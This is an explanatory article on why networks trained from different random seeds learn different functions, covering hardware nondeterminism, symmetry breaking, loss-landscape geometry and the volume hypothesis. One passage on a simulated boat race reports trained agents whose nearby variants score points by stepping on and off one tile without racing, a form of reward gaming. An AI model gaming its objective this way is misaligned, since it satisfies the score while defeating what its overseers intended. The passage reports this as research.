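# Why neural networks trained from random initialisation depend on the seed

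## What a random seed sets, and what was known before 2018

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. By long-standing convention, training starts from weights drawn at random. Two runs of the same network on the same examples, with different starting weights, can fit those examples equally well but give different outputs for an input outside the training data.

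Networks trained with different seeds can disagree widely on individual examples even when their overall accuracy is nearly the same. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random choices between runs. Accuracy on the test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Yet 36.2% of the runs classified one particular test image correctly.

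### A network with nine weights

A very small network is enough to show how this can happen. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and its task is exclusive-or (XOR): the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Hidden unit $j$ computes

$$h_j(x) = s(u_{j1}x_1 + u_{j2}x_2 + b_j), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the output unit computes $f(x) = s(a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + c)$. Counting the constants $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ as weights, there are nine. Write $\theta$ for the list of all of them and $p$ for their number, so here $p = 9$. The width $m$ is the number of units in the hidden layer, here 2. The training set has $n = 4$ examples, the four corners of a square; $X$ stands for the training inputs and $Y$ for their targets.

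The loss is a number that measures how badly the network misses its targets, for instance

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;\theta) - y_i\big)^2.$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ in small steps, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Back-propagation is the usual method for computing the gradient $\nabla L$. The starting point $\theta_0$, called the initialisation, is the random draw of the weights before training. The untrained network already computes some arbitrary function $f_0$, called the initial function.

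Here are two weight settings that solve the task.

| Setting | Hidden unit 1 ($u_{11}, u_{12}, b_1$) | Hidden unit 2 ($u_{21}, u_{22}, b_2$) | Output unit ($a_1, a_2, c$) | Output at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, −10 | 20, 20, −30 | 20, −20, −10 | 0.99995 |
| B | 20, −20, −10 | −20, 20, −10 | 20, 20, −10 | 0.00005 |

Both settings come within 0.0001 of the target on all four training examples. Neither reaches a loss of exactly zero, because $s$ never quite outputs 0 or 1. This is one reason to use the term near-global minima, which covers weight settings whose loss is at or very close to the lowest possible value. At the centre of the square, A outputs almost 1 and B almost 0. A classifies points as 1 inside a diagonal strip that contains the centre, while B classifies points as 0 inside a strip along the other diagonal, which also contains the centre. The four examples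 give no reason to prefer either setting. A run that starts beside one of them will end beside it, because the gradient there is nearly zero and the weights hardly move.

This network is already overparameterised because it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. With the six hidden-unit weights fixed at their values for A, the three output weights alone can fit every example. Modern networks are far more overparameterised, often with many times more weights than examples.

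### What the seed fixes and what it leaves loose

A computer generates "random" numbers with a deterministic rule that starts from a given number, the random seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that when the seed is fixed, the generator repeats the same sequence and training can repeat the same result, if everything else in the environment stays the same.

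Besides the starting weights, the seed usually fixes the data order, because in practice each training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and the program reshuffles the data before each pass through the training set (an epoch). It often also fixes the random cropping or flipping of training images (data augmentation) and the choice of units set to zero during training (dropout).

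Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among parallel workers, which can return their results in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured the effect for one operation in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, and found an output difference of 0.003%. Users can switch this behaviour off, but doing so reduces speed by roughly 15%.

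Even a difference that small can change the trained network. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once the experimenters had fixed every random choice. On a GPU, with the same choices fixed, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks disagreed noticeably. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports the same outcome after a check that the starting weights and the batches were the same in each run. PyTorch's documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), still warns that identical seeds may give different results on different platforms. It also lists several fast implementations of attention, the central operation in language models, whose gradient computation is nondeterministic by default.

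The effect of the seed in an experiment usually combines several sources of variation, and repeating a run with the same seed on a GPU may give a different result. The theory that began in 2018 mostly assumes exact arithmetic, no dropout and a gradient computed on the whole training set, which leaves the initialisation as the only source of randomness.

### Why the weights cannot all start equal

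An obvious way to get rid of the randomness would be to start every run from the same simple point, say with all weights equal. The XOR network shows why this fails. The gradient for the input weights of hidden unit $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, a_j\, s'(z_{ij})\, x_i,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the total input to unit $j$ on example $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the error signal at the output unit, which both hidden units share. If the two units start with equal weights, every factor in the sum is the same for both. They receive identical updates, so they are still equal after the first step, and after every later one. The network then behaves as if it had a single hidden unit. One hidden unit can only divide the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates the two XOR corners with target 1 from the two with target 0. Training would never succeed.

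The same thing happens layer by layer in a deep network. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that when every weight is zero, each hidden layer acts as though it had one neuron, however wide it is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that shuffling the data doesn't help, because both units still receive the same batch, but that dropout would make them differ because it treats units differently. Drawing each weight independently at random makes the units differ from the start.

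This was long taken as proof that starting weights must be random, but Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) showed in *Beyond Signal Propagation* that random starting weights are not required. They built a deep image classifier, ConstNet, in which almost every weight starts at zero and all the units in a layer start out identical. Connections that skip over layers carry the signal through at the start. Trained on CIFAR-10 on ordinary GPUs, ConstNet reached 95.37% test accuracy, against 95.40% for the same architecture with a standard random initialisation. Accuracy fell to 24.79% when they forced the GPU to compute deterministically, which showed that rounding noise alone had been enough to make the units differ in the ordinary runs.

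With the zero start, training ran a few epochs behind, sometimes stalled for a while at chance level, and failed at high learning rates. Training, then, needs some asymmetry between units, and random starting weights are a convenient way to supply it. A fixed starting point may not make the outcome unique either, since in ConstNet the uncontrolled timing of parallel additions breaks the symmetry.

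### Two results from 1990

The inventors of back-propagation reported that it rarely got stuck in poor solutions. Researchers usually drew the starting weights uniformly between $-\rho$ and $\rho$, with $\rho$ at most 0.5. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack used the nine-weight XOR network to test how much back-propagation's success depended on this choice of starting weights.

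Their first experiment tested 114 combinations of learning rate, momentum (a term that carries part of the previous step into the next) and $\rho$, which ranged from 0.1 to 10. For each combination, they trained between 8 and 8,355 networks for up to 50,000 epochs. Failures to learn XOR were rare only for $\rho$ up to about 0.5. For $\rho$ between 2 and 4, the failure rate ranged from 5% to 50%.

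Kolen and Pollack's second experiment used no randomness. They fixed seven of the nine starting weights, varied the other two across a grid from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and trained from each of the 40,000 grid points for up to 200 epochs. A map of the time to convergence showed intricate regions of fast and slow learning. They made similar maps for the simpler "or" function and zoomed in until neighbouring starts differed by 0.000016 in a weight. The boundaries between regions stayed complicated at every scale, much like a fractal. Sorting the final networks by the signs of their nine weights gave 37 groups, and nearly identical starting weights could lead to different groups.

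The evidence has limits. Sign patterns are a crude way to tell solutions apart, as Kolen and Pollack acknowledge, and some of the 37 groups contain networks that had not finished learning. Swapping the two hidden units can also change the signs without changing the function. The learning rates in the XOR maps were large, from 2.75 to 3.5, and a large step can cross a boundary that a small one would follow. The networks were trained on all four possible XOR inputs, so there were no new inputs on which to measure disagreement. The result is about the final weights, which is a weaker finding than one about predictions. Still, Kolen and Pollack were right to advise researchers to publish their exact starting weights, because others cannot replicate the results without them.

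Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image classifier, changed one very slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order with the same augmentation. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. These were separated by a large loss barrier, which is the extra loss along the straight line between the two final weight settings. Reordering the hidden units to match the copies up did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the networks differ in function and not just in the labelling of their units. The same small change had far less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training.

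The experiment is also evidence against the popular description of this behaviour as chaos. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, whereas neighbouring paths in a textbook chaotic system separate exponentially. Shallower, wider networks were more stable, though still not fully stable at the start.

The other paper from 1990, Hansen and Salamon's *Neural Network Ensembles*, made use of this variation. It proposed training several similar networks and combining their answers, and showed that this can reduce the error that remains after careful tuning. Suppose three networks vote, each is wrong on 20% of inputs, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$, about half the error of one network. If all three always made the same mistakes, voting would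 not reduce the error.

The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on its networks making independent errors. A later paper, *Combining the Predictions of Multiple Classifiers*, questioned whether they do, because standard practice starts every network near the origin of weight space. It proposed choosing the starting weights by competitive learning, a method that groups the inputs without using their labels. Taken together with Kolen and Pollack's work, this suggests a tradeoff, since small starting weights make training reliable but may also make the trained networks more alike than is ideal for an ensemble.

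### Networks that fit random labels

None of this work settled how tightly the training data constrain a large network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the clearest answer before 2018 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing the learning rate or other settings. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation.

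| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
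| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks that fitted random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. They had memorised the training set, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

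Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs whatever on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates each. The units here are ReLUs, which output $\max(z, 0)$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Choose a direction, using $d$ weights, along which the $n$ inputs project to $n$ different points on a line.
2. Give each of the $n$ hidden units a threshold, so that one threshold lies just below each point. That uses $n$ more weights.
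3. Record the output of every unit on every input in a table. Sorted by position, the table is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it has an inverse.
4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the last $n$ weights, which combine the units into the desired outputs.

The theorem also applies to the training set plus one new input. With two more weights, the network can fit every training example exactly and also produce any chosen output at the new input. Fitting the data therefore doesn't determine the prediction in a large network, just as it doesn't in the nine-weight one. Zhang and colleagues asked about linear models, "do all global minima generalize equally well?"

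They did not compare seeds, so their experiment doesn't show how much two runs on the true labels would differ. As the second and fourth columns of percentages show, the same networks that could memorise noise reached up to 85.75% accuracy on new images when the labels were real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as the core of the puzzle: the set of functions the learning algorithm can reach is not simple, yet the algorithm generalises well. The architecture and the training procedure must favour some solutions over others, but that preference may not be strong enough to make the starting point irrelevant.

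By 2017, researchers knew that a large network can fit its data in many ways and that small changes at the start of training can alter where it ends. They did not know how many near-global minima there are, what shape the set of them has, or which one gradient descent reaches from a given $\theta_0$. They also could not calculate, for a given architecture and training set, how much the predictions at a new input would vary across random draws of the starting weights.

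## How many near-global minima there are: results from 2018 onwards

A network with smooth units and more weights ($p$) than training examples ($n$) usually has infinitely many near-global minima. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the weight settings with zero loss typically form a continuous surface of dimension $p - n$. If a network has a million more weights than examples, that surface has a million dimensions. How much the seed affects predictions then depends on whether the networks on the surface predict differently, and on which of them training reaches.

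### One equation per training example

The error on example $i$ is $r_i(\theta) = f(x_i;\theta) - y_i$. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so it is zero exactly when every $r_i$ is zero. Fitting the data perfectly means solving the $n$ equations $r_i(\theta) = 0$ in $p$ unknowns.

Each equation normally removes one dimension. In three-dimensional space, $x^2+y^2+z^2=1$ leaves a two-dimensional sphere, and adding $z=0$ leaves a circle, which has one dimension. There are exceptions: the plane $z=1$ touches the sphere at a single point, and $z=2$ misses it altogether. Cooper's proof handles the exceptions in four steps:

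1. Collect the errors into one map, $H(\theta) = (r_1(\theta),\dots,r_n(\theta))$, which takes $p$ weights to $n$ numbers. The zero-loss set contains every $\theta$ with $H(\theta)=0$.
2. Let $J$ be the $n\times p$ matrix whose $i$-th row is the gradient of $f(x_i;\theta)$ with respect to the weights. If the rows of $J$ are linearly independent at every zero-loss $\theta$, the implicit function theorem makes the set a smooth surface of dimension $p-n$. (The plane $z=1$ touches the sphere exactly where the gradients of the two equations are parallel.)
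3. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, states that the values of $H$ at which this independence fails somewhere have zero volume in $n$-dimensional space. If 0 happens to be one of them, there is a good value $r = (r_1,\dots,r_n)$ as close to 0 as one likes.
4. Replace each target $y_i$ by $y_i + r_i$. The zero-loss set for the altered data is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension $p-n$.

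The proof requires the activation function (the function each hidden unit applies to its input) to be smooth, as $s$ and tanh are. ReLU doesn't qualify without modification because it has a corner at zero. The small change to the targets in step 4 is a mild condition, since real measurements contain some error anyway.

Cooper proved separately that the set is not empty when the last hidden layer has at least $n$ units and the activation is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones, like a ReLU with its corner rounded off. The proof uses the same triangular table as the memorisation theorem of Zhang and colleagues. It doesn't cover tanh, and for CIFAR-10 it would require 50,000 units in one layer. But much narrower networks fit their data in practice, and the dimension count applies to them whenever a perfect fit exists.

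The XOR network has $p=9$ parameters and $n=4$ training examples. No weights reach zero loss with targets of 0 and 1. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.9999, slightly adjusted versions of both A and B fit exactly, and the perfect fits around each form a surface of dimension $p-n=5$.

To fit $n$ training examples perfectly, a network with $p$ weights and $b$ outputs has to satisfy $bn$ equations, which leaves $p - bn$ dimensions. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It had 1,209,866 weights and ten outputs, so with smooth units and a squared loss, its perfect fits would form a surface of dimension $1{,}209{,}866 - 500{,}000 = 709{,}866$. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would mean satisfying about 1.28 billion equations, far more than the number of weights in such networks.

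To classify every training image correctly, a network only has to give the right class the highest output. This condition is a set of inequalities, which don't lower the dimension, so the weights that reach 100% training accuracy fill a region with positive volume. Random guessing has some chance of hitting that region, but zero chance of hitting a surface of lower dimension. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no zero-loss surface, because it approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit.

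Cooper also worked out the shape of the loss near the surface. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, is

$$\nabla^2 L = J^\top J + \sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\nabla^2 r_i .$$

At every point on the surface, each $r_i$ is zero, so only the $J^\top J$ term of the Hessian is left. It has $n$ positive eigenvalues and $p-n$ zero ones, so the loss curves upwards in $n$ directions and is flat in the other $p-n$, whereas at an ordinary isolated minimum it would curve upwards in all $p$. Earlier measurements on trained networks had found roughly this pattern, with most eigenvalues near zero, some clearly positive and a few slightly negative.

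### Copies that compute the same function

Many points in the zero-loss set are the same network written down differently. Take one hidden layer of tanh units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \tanh(u_j\cdot x + b_j) + c .$$

Reordering the units doesn't change the sum, and $m$ units have $m!$ orders. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, flipping the signs of $u_j$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ together has no effect either, and there are $2^m$ ways to choose which units to flip. If no two units are alike and none is idle, a network of width 10 therefore has

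$$2^{10}\times 10! = 1{,}024 \times 3{,}628{,}800 = 3{,}715{,}891{,}200$$

equivalent copies. For 512 units the number of orders alone has 1,167 digits. ReLU units don't allow the sign flip, but multiplying a unit's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so each ReLU network has infinitely many copies.

These copies do not make predictions depend on the seed, because they all predict the same thing. The usual random initialisation gives every order of the hidden units and both signs the same probability. If two starts differ only in the order or signs of their hidden units, the same is true of their weights after every step of gradient descent. Training is therefore equally likely to end at any of the 3.7 billion copies. Because two runs can end at different copies, the distance between their final weights is a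 poor measure of how much they disagree, which is why Kwok and colleagues matched up the hidden units before comparing their copies.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, worked out what happens to such copies as a network gets wider. They considered reorderings only. Suppose the smallest network that can reach zero loss has $r$ hidden units and one solution, apart from the order of its units. It then has $r!$ isolated minima. Adding a single unit joins all of them into one connected set, because the spare unit lets any other unit change places:

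1. The spare unit has output weight zero, so its input weights can move freely. Move them until they equal those of unit 1.
2. The two units now compute the same thing. Shift the output weight gradually from unit 1 to the spare, keeping the sum constant.
3. Unit 1 now has output weight zero and has become the spare.

The loss stays at zero throughout, and the function does not change. Repeating the move gives every possible order of the hidden units. The connected set is made of flat pieces, 12 of them when the smallest network that reaches zero loss has two hidden units and 60 when it has three. In deeper networks, one extra unit in each hidden layer is enough to connect the minima.

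Şimşek and colleagues also proved that there are no other perfect fits if the data cover the whole input space and the activation meets a technical condition, so every seed that reaches zero loss gives the same function. To illustrate this, they trained 50 networks of width 10 from random starts on data from a network of width 4. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of one of the four original units or part of a group whose output weights cancelled.

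With fewer spare units, the seed affected whether training reached a global minimum at all. Networks of width 5 reached one from only some of 50 random starts, while networks of width 45 did so consistently. Şimşek and colleagues attribute this to the number of saddle points, places where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Saddles created by symmetry greatly outnumber the pieces of the global-minimum set when a large network has few spare units, and the reverse is true when it has many.

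### Solutions that predict differently

With a finite training set, the zero-loss surface also contains networks that disagree on new inputs. Let $x^*$ be an input outside the training set. Requiring a particular output at $x^*$ adds one equation, so the perfect fits that give that output normally form a surface of dimension $p-n-1$. Of the $p-n$ independent flat directions, one changes the prediction at $x^*$ and the rest can be chosen to leave it unchanged. The exception is an input whose gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x^*)$ is a linear combination of the training gradients, for which no small move along the surface changes the prediction to first order.

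Fixing the outputs on $k$ new inputs removes $k$ flat directions, or $bk$ if the network has $b$ outputs. For the CIFAR-10 network above, fixing the outputs on the 10,000 test images would remove 100,000 of its 709,866 flat directions. Moving along the remaining 609,866 would change the weights but not the training or test outputs. The other 100,000 are still enough to change every test prediction.

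Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, mention a simple case. Several pixels are blank in every image in their set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels have no effect on the network's outputs for that set. The weights would affect its prediction for an image with ink in one of those pixels. If the pixels are also blank in the training images, the gradient for those weights is always zero, and they keep the values the seed gave them.

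### Low-loss paths between minima

A curved path can often avoid the loss barrier that Kwok and colleagues found on the straight line between two networks. In 2018, groups led by Garipov and by Draxler each trained the same network twice, reached two different minima, and could often build a path between them along which the loss rose very little. *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) connects this result with the zero-loss surface. The dimension theorem allows the surface to have several separate pieces, and the proofs that it is connected rest on strong assumptions, typically that the network is much wider than those in use. Şimşek and colleagues also cite a counterexample constructed by Kuditipudi and colleagues, a small dataset for which an overparameterised ReLU network has isolated global minima.

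Two networks joined by a low-loss path can still disagree, because the loss measures only the fit to the training data. Predictions on other inputs can change all the way along the path.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, explore the flat region around a single trained network. They measure how far the outputs drift from the original network's outputs on a fixed set of probe inputs, and compute the directions in which this drift barely changes. They take a small step along these directions, then use a few steps of gradient descent to reduce the drift. When the drift gets too large, they recompute the directions. The steps can be random or steered towards networks with a chosen property.

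They tried this on a small recurrent network, which keeps an internal state as it reads a sequence. It had to remember the last signal on each of three channels, which makes eight possible memories. The trained network stored them as eight stable points. After a random walk, the eight points had merged into one continuous set with eight regions, and the internal state kept drifting within its region while the output stayed correct. Two networks from steered walks also solved the task, but one was worse at recovering from disturbances and the other lost its memories over long delays. Both weaknesses appeared only in conditions outside the training task.

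In a larger test, they adjusted an image classifier with 22 million weights to make its internal representations as different from the original's as possible, while keeping its outputs on 512 images nearly fixed. The weights changed by 1.3% in norm. By a standard similarity measure, the adjusted network was less similar to the original than seven other trained models and an untrained network were. Its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%.

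Huang and colleagues ran the test closest to a practical concern in a simulated boat race, where a program earns points for entering certain tiles but is meant to go round the track. All ten trained programs raced as intended. The researchers then searched near each one for a program that behaved differently but earned the same number of points. Three of the ten searches found one that stepped on and off a single tile without making progress.

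Because these searches are deliberate, they show what lies near a trained network but give little evidence of where training from different seeds usually leads. In the memory task, ten networks trained from different seeds had representations close to the original's, while the steered walks reached representations much further away. The match on the probe inputs is also only approximate, and it doesn't guarantee a match on other inputs. One of their measurements agrees with Cooper's count. On subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the fraction of flat directions rose with width and fell with the number of classes, as the formula $1 - bn/p$ would suggest.

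### How the volume shrinks with the loss

Training stops at a small positive loss, so the relevant set is a thin layer around the zero-loss surface. Its volume follows from the curvature. At a point on the surface, let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be coordinates along the $n$ curved directions and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ the corresponding eigenvalues. Close to the surface,

$$L \approx \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i z_i^2 .$$

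The condition $L\le\varepsilon$ then describes an $n$-dimensional ellipsoid with half-axes $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$. Its volume is

$$V_n\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_i}} \;=\; V_n\,\frac{(2\varepsilon)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n}},$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of the unit ball in $n$ dimensions. Moving along the surface does not change the loss, so the volume of the layer over a small patch is this number times the area of the patch. It shrinks like $\varepsilon^{n/2}$.

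Scherlis and Belrose give the general rule that the volume near a minimum scales as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda = p/2$ when the loss curves in all $p$ weight directions. On Cooper's surface the loss curves in only $n$ directions, so the exponent is $n/2$ and does not depend on the number of weights. The derivation assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small and the rows of $J$ are independent; otherwise the exponent can differ.

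Halving the allowed loss divides the volume by four in the XOR network with softened targets. With 50,000 images and ten outputs, it divides the volume by $2^{250{,}000}$, so nobody could find a low-loss network for such a dataset by guessing.

The exponent is the same everywhere on the smooth surface, so lowering $\varepsilon$ does not change each region's share of the volume. That share depends on the region's area and on the product of the curvatures. The layer is thicker in flat regions, so a network chosen at random from those with low loss is more likely to be in one. The volume hypothesis is that these differences in volume determine which function a trained network computes, and that gradient descent is little more than an unbiased way of finding low loss.

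### Training compared with random sampling

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the hypothesis by comparing how often training finds a function with how often random weights that fit the data give the same one. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different functions. They trained the network a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches), stopping each run when it first classified every training image correctly.

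Guessing random weights until some fit is infeasible with 10,000 training examples. Mingard and colleagues instead sampled a million functions from the distribution that random weights would give if the hidden layers were infinitely wide, conditioned on the training data. This distribution has an exact formula. The samples and the training runs had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each set, and the probabilities of individual functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

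The experiment therefore shows that the seed affects what a network learns, but only within strong limits. A million seeds gave hundreds of different sets of answers for 100 images, a tiny fraction of the $10^{30}$ that the training data allowed.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled real networks instead of using the infinite-width formula. Their procedure, called guess and check, draws random weight vectors until one classifies every training example correctly. They reported that these networks predicted new inputs about as well as networks trained with SGD and reached a similar training loss, and concluded that the preference for good solutions doesn't come from gradient descent.

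In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced the agreement to the choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes and training effectively stops early, leaving the boundary between the classes close to the training points. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, then did the same with standard, properly scaled starting weights. The table compares their results with those of Mingard and colleagues.

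| Experiment | Training examples | Test error after gradient-based training | Test error of random networks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues, true labels | 10,000 | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Mingard and colleagues, 20% of labels randomised | 10,000 | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Peleg and Hein, weights between −1 and 1 | 16 | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| Peleg and Hein, standard start | 16 | 3.7% | about 17% |

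With ReLU units, rescaling the initial weights does not affect random guessing, because it only rescales the outputs and leaves the predicted class the same, but it made a large difference to SGD. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to continue training networks that they had found by guessing and that already classified the training images perfectly. Almost all of these networks improved on the test images. In this setting, weights that generalise well must therefore occupy a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data, and gradient descent moves towards them.

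Widening the networks improved those trained with SGD but left those found by random guessing about the same. Width also did not change the probability that a random guess fits the data. Deeper networks did worse when found by guessing, and the same or worse when trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets of up to a few dozen images.

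*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* partly agrees with Peleg and Hein's results. It proves that, for matrix factorisation (a simplified model of a network), guess and check gets worse as width grows and is inferior to gradient descent. It also proves that guess and check gets better with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured.

Mingard and colleagues and Peleg and Hein probably disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If the volumes of different functions vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, almost any procedure that lowers the loss will end in one of the largest. When the volumes are more even, the optimiser's own bias has more effect on which function it finds. Mingard and colleagues found that the match between random sampling and training became tighter as they raised the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, but broke down when they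 randomised a fifth of the labels. The functions found by both methods then still covered 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Peleg and Hein's sixteen training images also leave the volumes fairly even, so a gap is expected there.

Even so, Mingard and colleagues never sampled the volume of a finite network. Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't carry over to practical networks. Guessing can't settle the question because it is feasible only for tiny training sets. Volume looks like a good first guide to which functions are likely when clean data are plentiful, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that gradient descent adds nothing.

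### Why random networks that fit can agree

Weights chosen at random, with no criterion except fitting the training data, can still predict well on new data. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), this is because networks turn most random weights into simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data tend to be right on new data too. The results of Chiang and colleagues held when the loss function was changed, but disappeared with an architecture built to lack this preference for simplicity.

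Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Suppose a small network, the teacher, produces the correct labels, and a larger network with random weights has probability $q$ of computing exactly the teacher's function. Guess and check then needs at most about $1/q$ guesses, and the guesses don't depend on the training data. It in effect chooses from a list of about $1/q$ functions fixed in advance, so by standard theory for finite lists, roughly $\ln(1/q)/\rho$ examples are enough for an error rate below $\rho$.

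$q$ is surprisingly large. In one example, each weight can take 256 values including zero, there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 10 hidden units and the large network has 1,000. To copy the teacher, 10 of the large network's units must have the teacher's input weights, which fixes 1,000 values. The output weights of those 10 units must match the teacher's, and the other 990 output weights must be zero. The remaining 99,000 input weights can be anything, because they feed units whose output weights are zero. So $q$ is at least $256^{-2{,}000}$, and about 222,000 examples guarantee an error below 5% with high probability. A bound that counted all 101,000 weights would require about 11 million examples.

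With two classes, two networks can disagree on an input only if one of them is wrong, so if both have an error rate below $\rho$, they disagree on less than $2\rho$ of inputs, whatever their weights. Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that the share of fitting networks with an error rate above $\rho$ is at most about $2\exp\!\big(-(\rho n - \ln(1/q))/6\big)$, which falls exponentially with the number of examples. With enough clean data, even networks chosen at random from the perfect fits can therefore make nearly the same predictions.

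The theorem requires correct labels, a small teacher and, for deep networks, weights restricted to a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, removed the last condition for ReLU networks of any depth. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the teacher has probability zero, so they showed that networks with weights close to those of a copy behave almost identically to it. For a teacher of width $w$ and depth $k$ inside a larger network of width $m$ and depth $D$, their bound on the error is roughly $wkmD/n$, ignoring logarithms. The bound grows in proportion to $m$, whereas the number of weights grows as $m^2$.

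They also allowed some labels to be wrong. If a fixed fraction of labels is corrupted, the bound levels off at roughly that fraction times the width. With a width of 1,000 and 1% of labels wrong, the bound is about 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The proof covers narrow networks with rare label errors. Mingard and colleagues found that random sampling still did fairly well with 20% of labels randomised, but that was an experiment on digits using the infinite-width formula.

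### Measured volumes

Other studies measure the size of the low-loss region around trained networks. The usual method, which dates back to Huang, Emam and colleagues in 2020, is to start at the trained weights, move in random directions until the network stops performing well, and compute a volume from the distances.

Scherlis and Belrose refined the method and measured the probability that a random start would land in the region, rather than the region's volume, which can be infinite. They defined the region by the network's outputs instead of its loss. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random weights have a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of matching its predictions to within 0.01 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), or around 12 decimal digits per weight. Estimates of this kind tend to be too low because a few very flat directions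 contribute most of the volume and random directions nearly always miss them.

They found that overfitted networks that predicted badly occupied smaller regions than networks that predicted well. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, though they think its strongest form, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false for real networks. They defend a weaker form, in which the chance of ending in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, but gradient descent favours some weights over others inside each region.

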